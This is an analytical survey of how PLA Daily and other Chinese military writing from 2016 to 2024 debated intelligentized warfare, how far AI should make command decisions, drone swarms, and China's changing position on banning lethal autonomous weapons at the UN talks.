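# Intelligentized warfare and autonomous weapons in PLA Daily and the Chinese military press, 2016 to 2024

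## The newspaper, its authors and the arrival of intelligentized warfare

Intelligentized warfare (智能化战争) is the term writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, use for the form of war they expect once artificial intelligence is used throughout weapons, command and support. The term spread through the Chinese military press from 2016. Officers and military academics used it in many signed articles, often in the newspaper PLA Daily (解放军报). They argued about how AI would change fighting and how much a machine should decide, and some also discussed the law on weapons that select their own targets.

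Foreign analysts have relied heavily on these articles because the PLA "has been opaque about its AI strategy and intentions", as Michael Dahm, a retired US Navy intelligence officer, wrote in *Chinese Debates on the Military Utility of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Researchers at American institutes such as the Center for a New American Security, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Jamestown Foundation have used them as evidence of what the Chinese military thinks. The quality of that evidence depends on who wrote an article, who published it, and what the party leadership had already said on the subject.

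### PLA Daily and its Military Forum

PLA Daily is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the PLA. It mostly publishes news of units, exercises and political work. Articles on military theory have their own page, Military Forum (军事论坛). In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, reviewed all of the roughly 370 theory articles from 2023 and reports that about four appeared every Tuesday and Thursday.

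The page looks like a small journal inside a newspaper. It names a responsible editor, and for several years it also printed an e-mail address at a commercial provider. Its standing columns have literary titles. PLA Daily of 7 May 2020, for instance, has a column for "contending views" (观点争鸣) and another called "examining the sword by lamplight" (挑灯看剑), a phrase from a Song-dynasty poem. One contributor that day warned that fear of falling behind could push the great powers into an AI arms race and lead them to field unreliable systems. On 18 May 2021, a long essay on the features of intelligentized war ran in a series for specialist essays on "studying military affairs, studying war, studying fighting". The editors publish worries as well as enthusiasm, and they invite some argument.

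Most of the authors whose positions are known teach or do research. *PLA's Perception about the Impact of AI on Military Affairs* (2022), by Iida Masafumi of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS), gives the affiliations of many PLA Daily contributors, who come from the National Defense University, the Academy of Military Science (the PLA's main think tank) and the Army Infantry College. Their job is to produce military theory. Few of them appear to command troops or buy weapons, which matters when inferring the PLA's plans from their articles.

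There are exceptions. In March 2017 PLA Daily carried the views of Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, who said that AI would speed up the transformation of armed forces. Liu was speaking as a delegate to the national legislature. His remarks deserve more weight than an infantry lecturer's essay in the same newspaper because of the office he held.

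Other outlets carry similar writing, and one article may turn up in several places:

- China Military Online (81.cn) is PLA Daily's website. It posts articles and page images from the paper, along with other material.
- The defence ministry's website reprints. It hosts a PLA Daily article of January 2016 that foreign scholars usually cite at the ministry's address, and in September 2019 it posted a piece on military intelligentization from Xinhua, the state news agency.
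- China National Defense Daily (中国国防报), a sister paper of PLA Daily with a focus on reserves and mobilisation, prints signed articles of its own. Iida cites one of February 2019 by Dong Jianmin on command in future war.
- People's Navy (人民海军) is the navy's newspaper and likewise prints its own contributors.

The reprinting can mislead readers, because a footnote to the defence ministry's website appears to cite the ministry's position when the text may be one officer's newspaper essay.

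### How much authority an article has

Analysts of Chinese politics rank texts by the office that issues them. Reports to party congresses and other Central Committee documents come first, because they set out what the whole leadership has agreed. Defence white papers, which the State Council Information Office issues, give the government's position. Strategy textbooks rank lower. The best known is *The Science of Military Strategy* (战略学), which the Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University publish in separate editions. The textbooks show what senior officers learn, but they don't commit the leadership to it.

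Chinese newspapers also have a hierarchy of authority, which foreign specialists worked out largely from the way Beijing warned its opponents before using force, as it did with Vietnam in 1978 and 1979. People's Daily, the newspaper of the Central Committee, ranks highest. Its editorials (社论) outrank its commentator articles (本报评论员文章), but both express the view of the paper and, through it, of the Central Committee. Ordinary signed articles express neither view. PLA Daily also publishes editorials and commentator articles, but they express only that newspaper's institutional view, which ranks at least a step below People's Daily in authority. The essays in Military Forum are signed articles and rank below PLA Daily's editorials and commentator articles.

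That ladder was made for reading threats in a crisis, and it works less well for a slow debate about future war. An analyst can learn almost nothing from a low-ranking essay about whether China is about to attack someone, but may still learn a good deal about which ideas are circulating at the military academies. An author's rank can also matter more than the form of the article. Readers treat an article in People's Daily as a leader's statement when a vice chairman of the Central Military Commission signs it, as Xu Qiliang did in November 2020.

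Dahm writes that the PLA Daily essays are "far from authoritative guidance", but that official publication brings "the tacit endorsement of the Chinese military establishment". Chris Bassler and Noon (2021), in the magazine *Defense One*, likewise call the theorists' writings "not authoritative". The meaning of "authoritative" varies, however. Dahm refers in the next paragraph to "authoritative commentaries" in the PLA's media, and Takagi calls PLA Daily an authoritative newspaper, which is true of the newspaper but does not establish the standing of any one essay in it. "Tacit endorsement" is best read narrowly, to mean that an editor at an official paper thought the argument fit to print. Military Forum can therefore publish essays that contradict each other, and sometimes does.

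Many essays also take an official phrase and expand on it. A PLA Daily essay of 30 March 2023 began with the 2022 party congress report's call to develop the strategy and tactics of "people's war", Mao's doctrine of war that relies on mass support, and then explained what the phrase ought to mean under modern conditions. Only the instruction in such an essay is official, so foreign readers who quote the author's explanation as policy give it much more authority than it has.

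### Informatized and intelligentized warfare

Both terms depend on a third, the "form of war" (战争形态), which is the PLA's expression for the general character of war in a period. A contributor to PLA Daily wrote on 20 June 2019 that a new form requires three things to change in kind, one after another: the technology of the main weapons, the organisation of forces, and the way those forces fight. The change in weapons technology is decisive, and the other two follow from it. In this scheme, war has developed from cold weapons through firearms and mechanized war to informatized war.

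Informatized warfare (信息化战争) has been the PLA's established concept of modern war since the early 2000s. Citing the 2013 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, Iida explains that war draws on materials, energy and information. Mechanized armies won by using the first two to physically destroy the enemy. In informatized war, information becomes the critical element. Networks connect the services for joint operations, and non-physical means such as cyberattacks can paralyse the enemy's chain of command.

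Intelligentized warfare has no official definition of comparable standing. Bassler and Noon wrote in September 2021 that the PLA had yet to adopt one. In PLA Daily in July 2018, Li Shijiang and two colleagues from the National Defense University defined it briefly as a "form of warfare that is supported primarily by AI technologies and methods". Li Minghai, of the same university, preferred a longer definition that includes the internet of things, intelligent weapons with matching strategies, and a battlefield that extends from land, sea, air and space to the electromagnetic, cyber and "cognitive" domains, where "cognitive" refers to people's perceptions and judgement. A contributor to PLA Daily of 11 February 2020 used a slogan to contrast informatized war, with "people in the loop", and intelligentized war, with "data in the loop". Kevin Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021), in *The PLA and Intelligent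 Warfare*, a study for the American research organisation CNA, summarise the concept as a future battlefield dominated by AI and autonomy.

The definitions reflect a disagreement about whether anything new has begun. Li Shijiang's group saw a military revolution on the scale of gunpowder or steam. Ren Zehua and Jing Bing, of the Army Infantry College, wrote in PLA Daily in March 2018 that intelligentized war was the highest form of informatized war, though they too thought it had passed beyond the older form. Li Dapeng, of the Naval University of Engineering, wrote in China Youth Daily that it was informatized war at a higher level and might still prove revolutionary, depending on how AI developed.

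The dispute matters in practice because, if intelligentized war is only the late stage of informatized war, the doctrine, organisation and equipment that the PLA has spent two decades building remain the right foundation. The June 2019 article leaned towards this view. Its author described war as moving into "an advanced stage" of informatized warfare, with increasingly visible intelligent features, and did not list intelligentized war among the forms that had already arrived.

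### From the first articles to party policy

The leadership's own words on the subject are few and short.

| Date | Official text | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Defence white paper | The form of war is developing towards informatization |
| May 2015 | Defence white paper | The form of war is "accelerating its evolution to informatization" |
| October 2017 | Report to the 19th party congress | "Speed up the development of military intelligentization" (加快军事智能化发展) |
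| July 2019 | Defence white paper | "Intelligent warfare is on the horizon" |
| November 2020 | Central Committee proposal for the 14th Five-Year Plan | Speed up the integrated development of mechanization, informatization and intelligentization |
| October 2022 | Report to the 20th party congress | Keep to that integrated development; study informatized and intelligentized warfare |

The newspaper debate had begun by 28 January 2016, when PLA Daily published Pang Hongliang's "The Intelligentization Military Revolution Starts to Dawn" (智能化军事革命曙光初现). Major General Wang Kebin had already written of intelligentization in 2015, as the third step of an information revolution, after digital equipment and networks. Pang's title instead called it a military revolution.

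Two foreign developments did the most to prompt the early writing. Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese military technology, described both in June 2017 in The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* ("digitalization"). One was the Third Offset Strategy, a Pentagon effort of the mid-2010s to preserve the American military lead through autonomy, robotics and AI. Kania cites Pang's article as evidence of how closely PLA writers studied the strategy. The other was AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. In Kania's account, the match seemed to capture the PLA's imagination "at the highest levels" because many officers saw Go as a model of strategic thought, and a program that could win at it might help command an army.

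Pang wrote roughly six weeks before the match, so AlphaGo cannot explain where the idea of an AI revolution in war came from. But the match does seem to have turned attention to command. Three days after the last game, China Military Online carried an article by Chen Hanghui on AI "disruptively" changing the rules. Kania cites it for the idea of a battlefield "singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human minds. Soon afterwards, the journal *China Military Science* ran a summary of a workshop on AlphaGo and command decisions. By January 2017, Yuan Yi was asking in the title of another article whether AI would command future wars.

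The Party then endorsed the concept in October 2017, when Xi Jinping called for faster military intelligentization at its 19th congress. Takagi writes that the concept did not come up at that congress, a mistake that makes the change in 2022 look more abrupt than it was.

PLA Daily then published steadily on the subject through 2018 and the first half of 2019, covering definitions, cooperation between soldiers and machines, and autonomous decisions. Dahm reports that the pace picked up after the July 2019 white paper but gives no count. Judging by their titles, at least three PLA Daily articles between September and November 2019 discussed how mechanization, informatization and intelligentization fit together, and a pair in January 2020 discussed what would change in intelligentized war and what would stay constant.

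The white paper's sentence on intelligentized war was brief, but it drew foreign attention. A NIDS commentary in September 2019 read it as a hint that Beijing had become aware of a new form of war. Dahm went further, arguing that the official English version hid a change of meaning. In his translation, the Chinese text describes an evolution *within* informatized war, whereas the official English has war moving *towards* it. The Chinese (向信息化战争演变) does mean "towards", so the official translation is sound on this point. It is weaker in the second half of the sentence, where it translates 初现端倪 as "on the horizon". The Chinese is closer to "the first signs have appeared", which is a slightly bolder claim.

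Dahm also sees a precedent in 2002, when a white paper announced the turn to informatization and military writers then spent years working out a doctrine. The sequence with AI was less tidy, since Pang's article preceded the corresponding white paper by three and a half years. *Once-in-a-generation change in PLA guidelines*, from the newsletter Pekingnology, traces the policy formula that came next to a speech Xi gave to the Politburo in July 2020. The Central Committee included the formula in its proposal for the 14th Five-Year Plan, published on 3 November, and Xu Qiliang explained it in People's Daily on 26 November, with mechanization as the base, informatization as the lead and intelligentization as the direction. The defence ministry announced the same day that the PLA had "basically" achieved mechanization, a goal dating from the 1950s. But Ren and Jing had already called for a "three-way"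 fusion of the same processes in a March 2018 article in PLA Daily.

The theorists may have supplied the leadership with an idea, or they may equally have been drawing on internal speeches or documents that outsiders had not seen. The public record is consistent with both explanations, and this uncertainty remains for anyone who uses these articles to predict policy.

The National Defense University's 2020 edition of *The Science of Military Strategy* added intelligentization to the textbooks and tied it firmly to party leadership of the armed forces. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) records that the 14th Five-Year Plan repeated the order for integrated development. By then, writers had a new example in the autumn 2020 war between Azerbaijan and Armenia, where public videos showed drones destroying tanks and artillery. Wu Zhizhong of the Academy of Military Science called it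 a "textbook example of drone warfare". According to the PLA Daily essay of May 2021, the time from spotting a target to striking it fell over a series of wars, from about three days in the Gulf War of 1991 to almost nothing in this one.

In his report to the 20th congress in October 2022, Xi used the word for "intelligent" or "intelligentized" three times. In an analysis for the Hudson Institute a month later, Takagi took this as a sign that the concept had gained acceptance in national defence policy. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 was one more foreign stimulus. During 2023 PLA Daily printed articles on what such language models could do for planning, training and propaganda, and others on why they would fail in combat.

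Xi's interest has lasted. Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), at the RAND Corporation, describe intelligentization as one of his top priorities. The PLA's formal strategic guideline changed more slowly than its vocabulary. Chai and Hsieh (2024) still gave the guideline as "winning informatized wars" in *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization*, a December study from Taiwan's defence research institute. They treated a switch to intelligentized wars as something the PLA might do later.

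## What the articles say about machines, commanders and weapons

PLA Daily's contributors disagreed early about whether AI would give the PLA a new kind of war to prepare for. On 9 March 2018, Ren Zehua and Jing Bing called intelligentized warfare the highest form of informatized warfare. In Iida's summary, they wrote that it had begun as one of three branches of informatized warfare. Digital warfare concerned the control of individual circuits, networked warfare concerned whole network systems, and intelligentized warfare concerned "collaborative intelligence" between people and machines. Ren and Jing thought intelligentized warfare had since "sublated" informatized warfare. Marxists use this term, which comes from Hegel, for a stage that overcomes an earlier one while preserving much of it.

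Li Shijiang and two colleagues at the National Defense University put more emphasis on the break with earlier warfare. On 26 July 2018 they wrote that science changes weapons, new weapons change how armies organise, fight and think, and these changes eventually transform the form of war itself. Their colleague Li Minghai made a more openly Marxist version of the argument in the journal *Qianxian* in 2019. He argued that the way a society produces things determines the way it fights, so a new form of war must follow once AI replaces the human brain in making calculations.

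Despite their labels, the two camps were not far apart. Both expected large changes, and Ren and Jing used the word "sublated" to claim both continuity and a break. Iida traces the disagreement to different forecasts about AI. Writers who expect it to match or surpass human intelligence fairly soon see a new form of war, while those who expect it to remain an aid see a later stage of the present one. If he is right, the dispute depends on a prediction about AI that military theorists have no special ability to make.

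### What a machine may decide

The argument for letting software decide is mostly about speed. PLA Daily's essay of 18 May 2021 presented its shrinking strike times as cycles of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), American fighter pilot John Boyd's model of combat decisions. In its figures, the time per cycle fell after the Gulf War to about three hours in Kosovo in 1999, 19 minutes in Afghanistan in 2001 and ten minutes in Iraq in 2003. The author wrote that at that pace, decisions based only on a commander's experience look "dull and slow".

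The essay gives no source for these figures, which seem to measure the time needed to find and hit a single target. They therefore support automating fire more than automating the command of a campaign. People also authorised most of the strikes in these wars, so armies became much faster without giving machines the decision to strike.

A group at the Academy of Military Science gave the most detailed answer on 18 April 2019. Iida names the lead author as Yuan Yun, who is probably the Yuan Yi who asked in January 2017 whether AI would command future wars. Iida's study first appeared in Japanese, which writes the character *yi* (艺) as 芸, which Chinese readers pronounce *yun*.

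Yuan's group divided command into three levels. At the tactical level, where units fight individual engagements, they expected AI to take the central role, including target selection and permission to attack. They argued that software reacts far faster than people and that the transfer of this authority was already accelerating. They wanted command systems to hold this authority in air defence, missile defence and network defence, where slow human reactions could lose the engagement. They said people should still command directly when an action is politically sensitive or has a special objective, or when the operational environment is complex.

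At the campaign level, where many engagements serve a larger aim, commanders would hand over to AI part of the work of planning operations, assigning tasks, selecting targets and allocating resources. The group expected this to save resources and speed up decisions. At the strategic level, people would keep control of personnel, of when to start and end combat, and of weapons that can cause mass casualties. AI would only assist at this level, even if the technology improved rapidly.

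The scheme is permissive despite the firm rule at the top. Yuan's group was willing to let software decide when to fire, the decision critics of autonomous weapons most want people to keep. The exceptions could return much of that control to people, since most battlefields are complex. But somebody has to recognise a sensitive case before the software fires, and the reason for delegating was that people are too slow. The levels are also hard to separate, because a missile-defence system that fires on its own in a tense standoff may start the fighting that people are supposed to decide on.

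Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei warned in PLA Daily on 7 May 2020 that when AI speeds up one side's decisions, the opponent has less time to respond, which gives each side more reason to strike first.

Li Minghai had gone further than Yuan's group in PLA Daily on 15 January 2019. Wang and Dotson (2019), in *The "Algorithm Game" and Its Implications for Chinese War Control*, identify him as a senior colonel and deputy director of a centre for war and crisis response at the National Defense University. He first described a division of labour in which people make the judgements that need artistry and machines process the data, then a "cloud brain" that would connect dispersed units and rebuild its network after a cyberattack. He thought neural networks might eventually make strategic decisions without human involvement if they kept advancing.

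Pollpeter and Kerrigan report that Li expected people to end up supporting the machines' decisions, but they also cite his article for the view that machines cannot replace human creativity. The two claims are consistent if people are indispensable now but may not be later.

Wang Ronghui, of the Army Academy of Armored Forces, took the opposite view on 30 April 2019. In Iida's summary, Wang held that machines cannot surpass human creativity or flexibility, and that people remain the "arbiters, designers and commanders of warfare". But Wang evidently thought human command of war was compatible with a good deal of autonomy in weapons. As Pollpeter and Kerrigan describe it, the same article also praised autonomous weapons for their ability to lie hidden over a wide area and then attack by surprise.

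Yang Wenzhe and Xu Chunlei co-wrote two articles in January 2020 that look like a debate, one on what stays the same in intelligentized war and one on what changes. In the article of 14 January, they and Fu Wanjuan argued that people would set the goals and provide the software and data, while AI carried out their orders. A week later, they and Hu Jianwen described command systems turning from an external tool into an extension of the commander's brain, a "command brain" (指挥大脑), and joint decisions by people and machines becoming the normal method. Taken together, the articles keep people in charge of a war's purpose but do not specify who would decide each action in it.

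A Hu Jianwen, who may be the same person, was more cautious in a PLA Daily article written with Wang Keqiang that May. The two complained that computers had taken over war games and made them less useful. The best-known successes, including the rehearsals for Pearl Harbor, predated computers. Hu and Wang wanted software to calculate routine matters such as movement and energy use, and people to make the command decisions.

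### The doctrine that people decide wars

None of these authors can easily contradict the principle that people, not things, decide wars. Mao Zedong argued this in 1938, when Japan had far better weapons, and PLA Daily repeated it on 30 March 2023 as part of the doctrine of people's war. The principle meant that a poorly armed force could make up for its equipment with morale and tactics, and it still justifies the political education of soldiers. An author who wrote that machines alone would decide wars would be disputing Mao and questioning the value of that education.

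In PLA Daily of 4 July 2019, Ma Rongsheng offered a way to reconcile the doctrine with AI. He expected "war between machines" to largely replace war between people, but quoted Engels as saying that people, not rifles, win battles. He argued that intelligent weapons do not reduce the human role, because people have transferred some of their functions to them.

Ma's argument makes the doctrine compatible with almost any degree of autonomy. If a weapon's choices count as those of the people who designed it, people still decide the war even if nobody approves individual shots. A statement that people remain decisive is therefore weak evidence that its author wants an officer to authorise each attack.

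Some writers wanted humans to keep making the decisions. One of the strictest essays, "Intelligentized Warfare Will Not Send People Away", appeared in People's Daily in September 2019. As quoted by Pollpeter and Kerrigan, it called for commanders at every level to make decisions personally and described total machine autonomy as "a disaster for the whole human race".

Most of the writers Pollpeter and Kerrigan studied held views somewhere between this one and Li Minghai's. Of the 52 articles in the sample, which date from October 2017 to December 2020, 69 per cent came from PLA Daily and 34 discussed cooperation between people and machines. Most writers wanted people to stay in command, especially of strategy, but to have only limited control over machines in tactical fighting. A minority expected machines to eventually replace people completely.

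### Swarms and other autonomous weapons

The writers agreed more about weapons. Iida found that they broadly expected unmanned systems to take the leading role on the battlefield, and swarms attracted particular interest. In PLA Daily on 16 July 2019, Chai Shan described a swarm as a group of unmanned platforms that organise themselves, adapt and communicate under the control of common algorithms.

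Chai compared swarms with attacks by expensive precision weapons. Swarms cost less than air-to-ground missiles and can complete the mission after losing some of their members. Because they are dispersed, they are also harder to destroy and more likely to get through the enemy's defences. Lan Shunzheng, of the Yuanwang think tank, added that cheap drones can impose heavy costs on a defender even when the defence succeeds, because an interceptor may cost far more than the drone it destroys.

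Swarms were one of four kinds of autonomous operation that Pollpeter and Kerrigan drew from articles of 2018 and 2019:

- In a "lone wolf" operation, a single unmanned system works independently (Li Minghai, January 2019).
- In a "Trojan horse" operation, unmanned systems move covertly to a preset position and attack by surprise (Lu Zhisheng, October 2018).
- In a swarm operation, many cheap platforms act together (also Lu).
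- In a "mothership" operation, a larger platform carries smaller ones close enough to overwhelm the defences (Dong Jianmin, June 2019).

In February 2020 PLA Daily published an article by Li Zhanghai and two colleagues on the uses of very small drones. Besides spying and reconnaissance, they proposed assassination, which they thought such drones could carry out more simply, safely and cheaply than missiles or special forces. A later PLA Daily essayist, writing on unmanned combat and how to counter it, described the killing of the Iranian nuclear physicist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in November 2020 as an attack that used AI.

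The same essay also listed ways to defend against a swarm by breaking it up, including attacks on the mothership, the network nodes and the links between drones. The network that makes a swarm resilient in Chai's account is therefore also a target. Dong Jianmin had already given an example from Syria, where 13 drones attacked Russian forces around the turn of 2018 and Russian troops used electronic warfare to take control of six of them. Those were simple drones, and a swarm that can navigate without outside signals would be harder to capture.

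Contributors to PLA Daily also admitted that the equipment lagged behind the theory. In the essay on countering unmanned combat, the writer called such combat "relatively low-level" for the time being and expected mixed groups of manned and unmanned systems to remain the most effective for a long time. On 20 April 2023 another contributor wrote that unmanned platforms still had little intelligence or autonomy and were poorly suited to a fast, fiercely contested battlefield. Their technical standards and performance also made them hard to combine with crewed vehicles and aircraft, according to this contributor, who wanted drones with enough autonomy to keep formation, avoid threats and carry out orders from a crewed platform.

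### The sceptics

Ma Rongsheng's July 2019 article in PLA Daily was the most direct criticism of the debate. He wrote that enthusiasm for AI research had led "to some degree" to exaggerated claims. He thought recent local wars had shown a few features of intelligentized war but were far from being fully intelligentized, and that intelligentized war would still be informatized war in essence. He rejected the idea that control of "intelligence" would replace control of land, sea and air, and criticised descriptions that reduced future war to algorithms or unmanned weapons.

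Ma also warned that an army dependent on algorithms and networks can lose its advantage if an enemy attacks them or turns them against their owner, or if they make a fatal error. He wanted the PLA to develop "counter-AI" technology alongside its own AI.

Ma's doubts were about timing and the quality of research, not the goal itself. He opened with the party congress's order to speed up intelligentization, and he wanted theorists to test their ideas in simulations and live exercises before putting them into doctrine. Iida found no one in the PLA debate who argued that AI would have only a minor effect on war, and Ma was among the most sceptical contributors.

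Zhang Xuehui, on the same page that day, gave a historical reason to distrust automated judgement. In 1950 the Chinese staff officer Lei Yingfu correctly predicted that American forces would land at Inchon in Korea. Zhang credited the prediction to a quantitative analysis of the forces combined with an assessment of General Douglas MacArthur's appetite for risk, and doubted that a computer simulation alone would have reached the same conclusion. The example is a single success chosen with hindsight, and a modern system could also take a commander's past behaviour into account. But the difficulty is real, because a rare decision by one person leaves little data to learn from.

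Xu and Yang's article of May 2020 gave the most systematic list of dangers. They thought AI would be unreliable in war because enemies would interfere with it, for instance by feeding it poisoned data. Unmanned forces would make it easier to start a war because they are cheap and keep casualties low, and an opponent might mistake an unmanned vehicle on another task for an attack. They also feared proliferation, since software is harder to track than hardware and terrorists could obtain it. They described the arms race as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each power accepts risks that all would do better to avoid.

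### The newspaper in 2023

Takagi's survey of PLA Daily for 2023 shows how common the subject had become. Of about 370 theory articles, 132 mentioned intelligentization or the military use of AI, or roughly 36 per cent. He counted the articles on four main uses:

| Use of AI | Articles | Share of the 132 | Share of all 370 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military decision-making | 40 | 30% | 11% |
| Unmanned weapons | 27 | 20% | 7% |
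| Cognitive domain | 14 | 11% | 4% |
| Situational awareness | 10 | 8% | 3% |

The four groups add up to 91, so at most a quarter of the year's theory articles dealt with one of these uses. Other articles covered training, logistics or weapons development. Command received more attention than weapons, as one might expect from authors who mostly teach and study military theory. The figures measure interest and do not distinguish enthusiasts from critics.

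The authors acknowledged a wide range of risks:

- Unmanned weapons could escape control, act against their operators' intentions or kill civilians indiscriminately.
- Biased, incomplete or deliberately corrupted data could cause AI to malfunction.
- Unmanned weapons could launch an unintended first strike, and operations could move too fast for political leaders to contain a crisis.
- Wars could become more frequent and breach the ethics and laws of war.
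- Language models such as ChatGPT could give arbitrary answers on military matters missing from their training data.

Some contributors nevertheless expected AI to take over command in stages. A language model would first help commanders find similar cases in the history of war, then draft whole operational plans. Eventually AI would dominate decisions from planning through combat. One argument was that AI had outscored 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam and might likewise surpass most commanders. The comparison is weak because an enemy tries to hide and falsify the information a commander needs, whereas exam candidates all get the same reliable question. Other articles in Takagi's survey raised this problem.

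Takagi also found a more general reply to the doubters: new forms of war might make their objections irrelevant, just as cars solved the seemingly insoluble problem of horse manure on London's streets. But the analogy fails for deception, because an enemy will keep using it whatever weapons are involved.

PLA Daily wrote more urgently about AI during the US-Israeli war against Iran. Its commentary described the war as the first in which AI was used throughout the cycle of operations, from intelligence analysis to assessment (Liu, *Iran war shows 'strategic value' of AI for China's military*). The newspaper called for faster adoption, above all in situational awareness, which was the subject of only ten of its theory articles in 2023.

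## Autonomous weapons law and the UN talks in Chinese military writing

While officers argued in PLA Daily about how much to leave to software, Chinese diplomats in Geneva were discussing whether to ban some autonomous weapons. The talks take place under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), which SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, describes as an umbrella treaty. Each of its five protocols bans or restricts one kind of weapon that causes needless suffering or harms civilians indiscriminately, and states can add more. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers comes up most often in the debate on autonomy because it banned a weapon before any army had used it.

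States held informal meetings on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) from 2014 to 2016, then set up a formal group of government experts, which first met in November 2017 (Arms Control Association, *'Killer Robot' Debates Planned*). The group works by consensus, so one state can block a result. *U.S., Russia Impede Steps to Ban 'Killer Robots'* (Klare, 2018) reports that the United States and Russia blocked a move towards binding restrictions at the August 2018 session. Before the review conference of December 2021, Human Rights Watch (2021) wrote that states had to either approve negotiations on a protocol or take the matter to another forum. States did neither, and the experts met again in 2022.

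By then the UN talks had two main blocs. Zhu Rongsheng, Qiao Guangyu and Su Shi (2023) describe them in a Chinese-language study for Tsinghua University, which draws on 21 interviews with delegates and six sessions the researchers attended. The United States and its allies want voluntary principles and "good practices". A group of 13 states, most of them developing countries, wants a binding treaty. China is in neither group. It has asked for a binding ban, but on terms that would leave most decisions to national governments.

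### China's position papers

In *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Kania (2018) traces how China's position changed. In a December 2016 paper, China supported a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems, modelled on the protocol on blinding laser weapons, "to fill the legal gap". In its next paper, in April 2018, it no longer called for a protocol, only for full consideration of how existing law applies. That paper also listed five characteristics that define a lethal autonomous weapon. Yet on 13 April, a few days after the paper came out, the Chinese delegation announced that it wanted to negotiate a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons.

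The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2018), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, then listed China among 26 states that supported a ban on the weapons. It also reported that the Chinese delegation had "stressed" that the ban would cover only their use, so China could still develop and build them. The laser protocol offers some precedent, since it forbids the use and transfer of blinding lasers but not their development.

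China's December 2021 paper dealt with military AI in general. Zhu Rongsheng and his colleagues mention its call for an accountability system and necessary operator training. They group it with NATO's 2021 AI strategy and the Pentagon's 2022 responsible-AI strategy as examples of major powers using soft ethical rules to supervise the technology.

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) returned to the treaty question and proposed dividing autonomous weapons into two categories. States would prohibit "unacceptable" weapons, again on the model of the laser protocol, and regulate "acceptable" ones. An acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous, but it must always be under human control, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. It must also comply with the main rules of the law of war, which require attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians,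 avoid civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and take precautions. Each country would choose its own measures for these weapons. China warned that general prohibitions could undermine countries' "legitimate defense capabilities".

### How a swarm fares under the definition

The unacceptable category covers very few weapons. Suppose a navy launches fifty small drones, each carrying an explosive charge, to search a stretch of coast for missile launchers. The drones choose which launchers to attack without human approval, but an officer can recall them by radio at any time.

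| Characteristic in China's papers | Does the swarm have it? |
|---|---|
| Lethality: a payload sufficient to kill | Yes |
| Autonomy: no human intervention or control during the entire task | Probably not, because the officer can step in throughout |
| Impossibility of termination | No, the officer can recall the drones |
| Indiscriminate killing, regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | No, the drones look for launchers |
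| Evolution: learning that expands its abilities beyond human expectations | No, if the navy fixes the software before launch |

The 2022 paper proposes banning only weapons that have all five characteristics. The swarm has one of them, so under the proposal it is acceptable if it is reliable and complies with the law of war.

If the enemy jams the radio, the officer can no longer intervene or call off the attack, so the swarm then has three of the characteristics. The ban still does not cover it, but it no longer meets the test for an acceptable weapon, because nobody can suspend it. The 2022 paper has no rule for weapons that fall between the two categories. This is a serious gap, since one of the main military reasons for making a weapon autonomous is to keep it working when communications fail.

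Kania (2020), in the Brookings Institution paper *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, criticised the 2018 version of the same list of characteristics. No military seems to want a weapon that its operators can never stop, and a weapon that kills regardless of target already violates the law of war. A ban on these terms would therefore forbid something that is mostly illegal already and that armies aren't trying to build.

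Other definitions do cover the swarm. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 applies to weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The PLA's official dictionary of 2011 defines an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. China's diplomats thus use a much narrower concept than its armed forces do. Even the 2019 proposal in PLA Daily to let software authorise tactical fire is compatible with the diplomatic position, provided an officer can switch the system off.

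### What PLA scholars wrote

It is hard to tell how closely the military newspapers followed the UN talks. Simple web searches turn up no article about them in PLA Daily or China National Defense Daily, but these searches are not thorough enough to show that the papers ignored the talks. PLA Daily did print worries about autonomy. Xu Zhidong and Yang Lei's May 2020 list of dangers included the possibility of human supervision weakening greatly or disappearing, from the tactical to the strategic level. They treated this as a threat to strategic stability and did not raise the legal question there.

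Scholars at the National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution, wrote directly about the talks in academic journals. Xu Nengwu and Long Kun published an article on the CCW debate in a Chinese international security journal in 2019, and in 2020 they urged China to gain influence in the talks while preparing for them to fail. They treated arms control as a contest over rules. Their advice is sensible because the talks run on consensus. A state can shape the vocabulary and definitions even if no treaty follows, but it may fall behind if it stops work on its own weapons in expectation of one.

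Zhu Qichao and Long Kun (2019) discussed the law at more length in a review of *Army of None*, a book on autonomous weapons by the American analyst Paul Scharre. Zhu headed an institute for national security and military strategy at the same university, where Long was a master's student, and both had helped translate the book into Chinese. Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon group that drafted Directive 3000.09, so the PLA scholars were introducing Chinese readers to the thinking behind the American rules.

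Most of the review is a careful summary of how three legal principles apply to autonomous weapons. On distinction, it says AI may recognise military equipment well but struggles to tell soldiers from civilians, or a real surrender from a fake one. Proportionality is easy to respect in the deep sea or in space, where there are few civilians, and very hard in a city. The rule against unnecessary suffering hardly applies to autonomous weapons, because it concerns how a weapon wounds people and not who decides to use it. The reviewers concluded that current AI could not easily satisfy the three principles, but left open whether later systems might.

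They also followed Scharre on control. The law of war binds people, and they wrote that giving machines full power over life and death would amount to freeing war from the law's restraint. They also took up his argument that in a crisis, a weapon that doesn't need communications gives the enemy less reason to strike satellites first, but leaders may be unable to stop it once they have agreed to end the fighting. Scharre's example is the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought because news of the peace agreement had not reached them.

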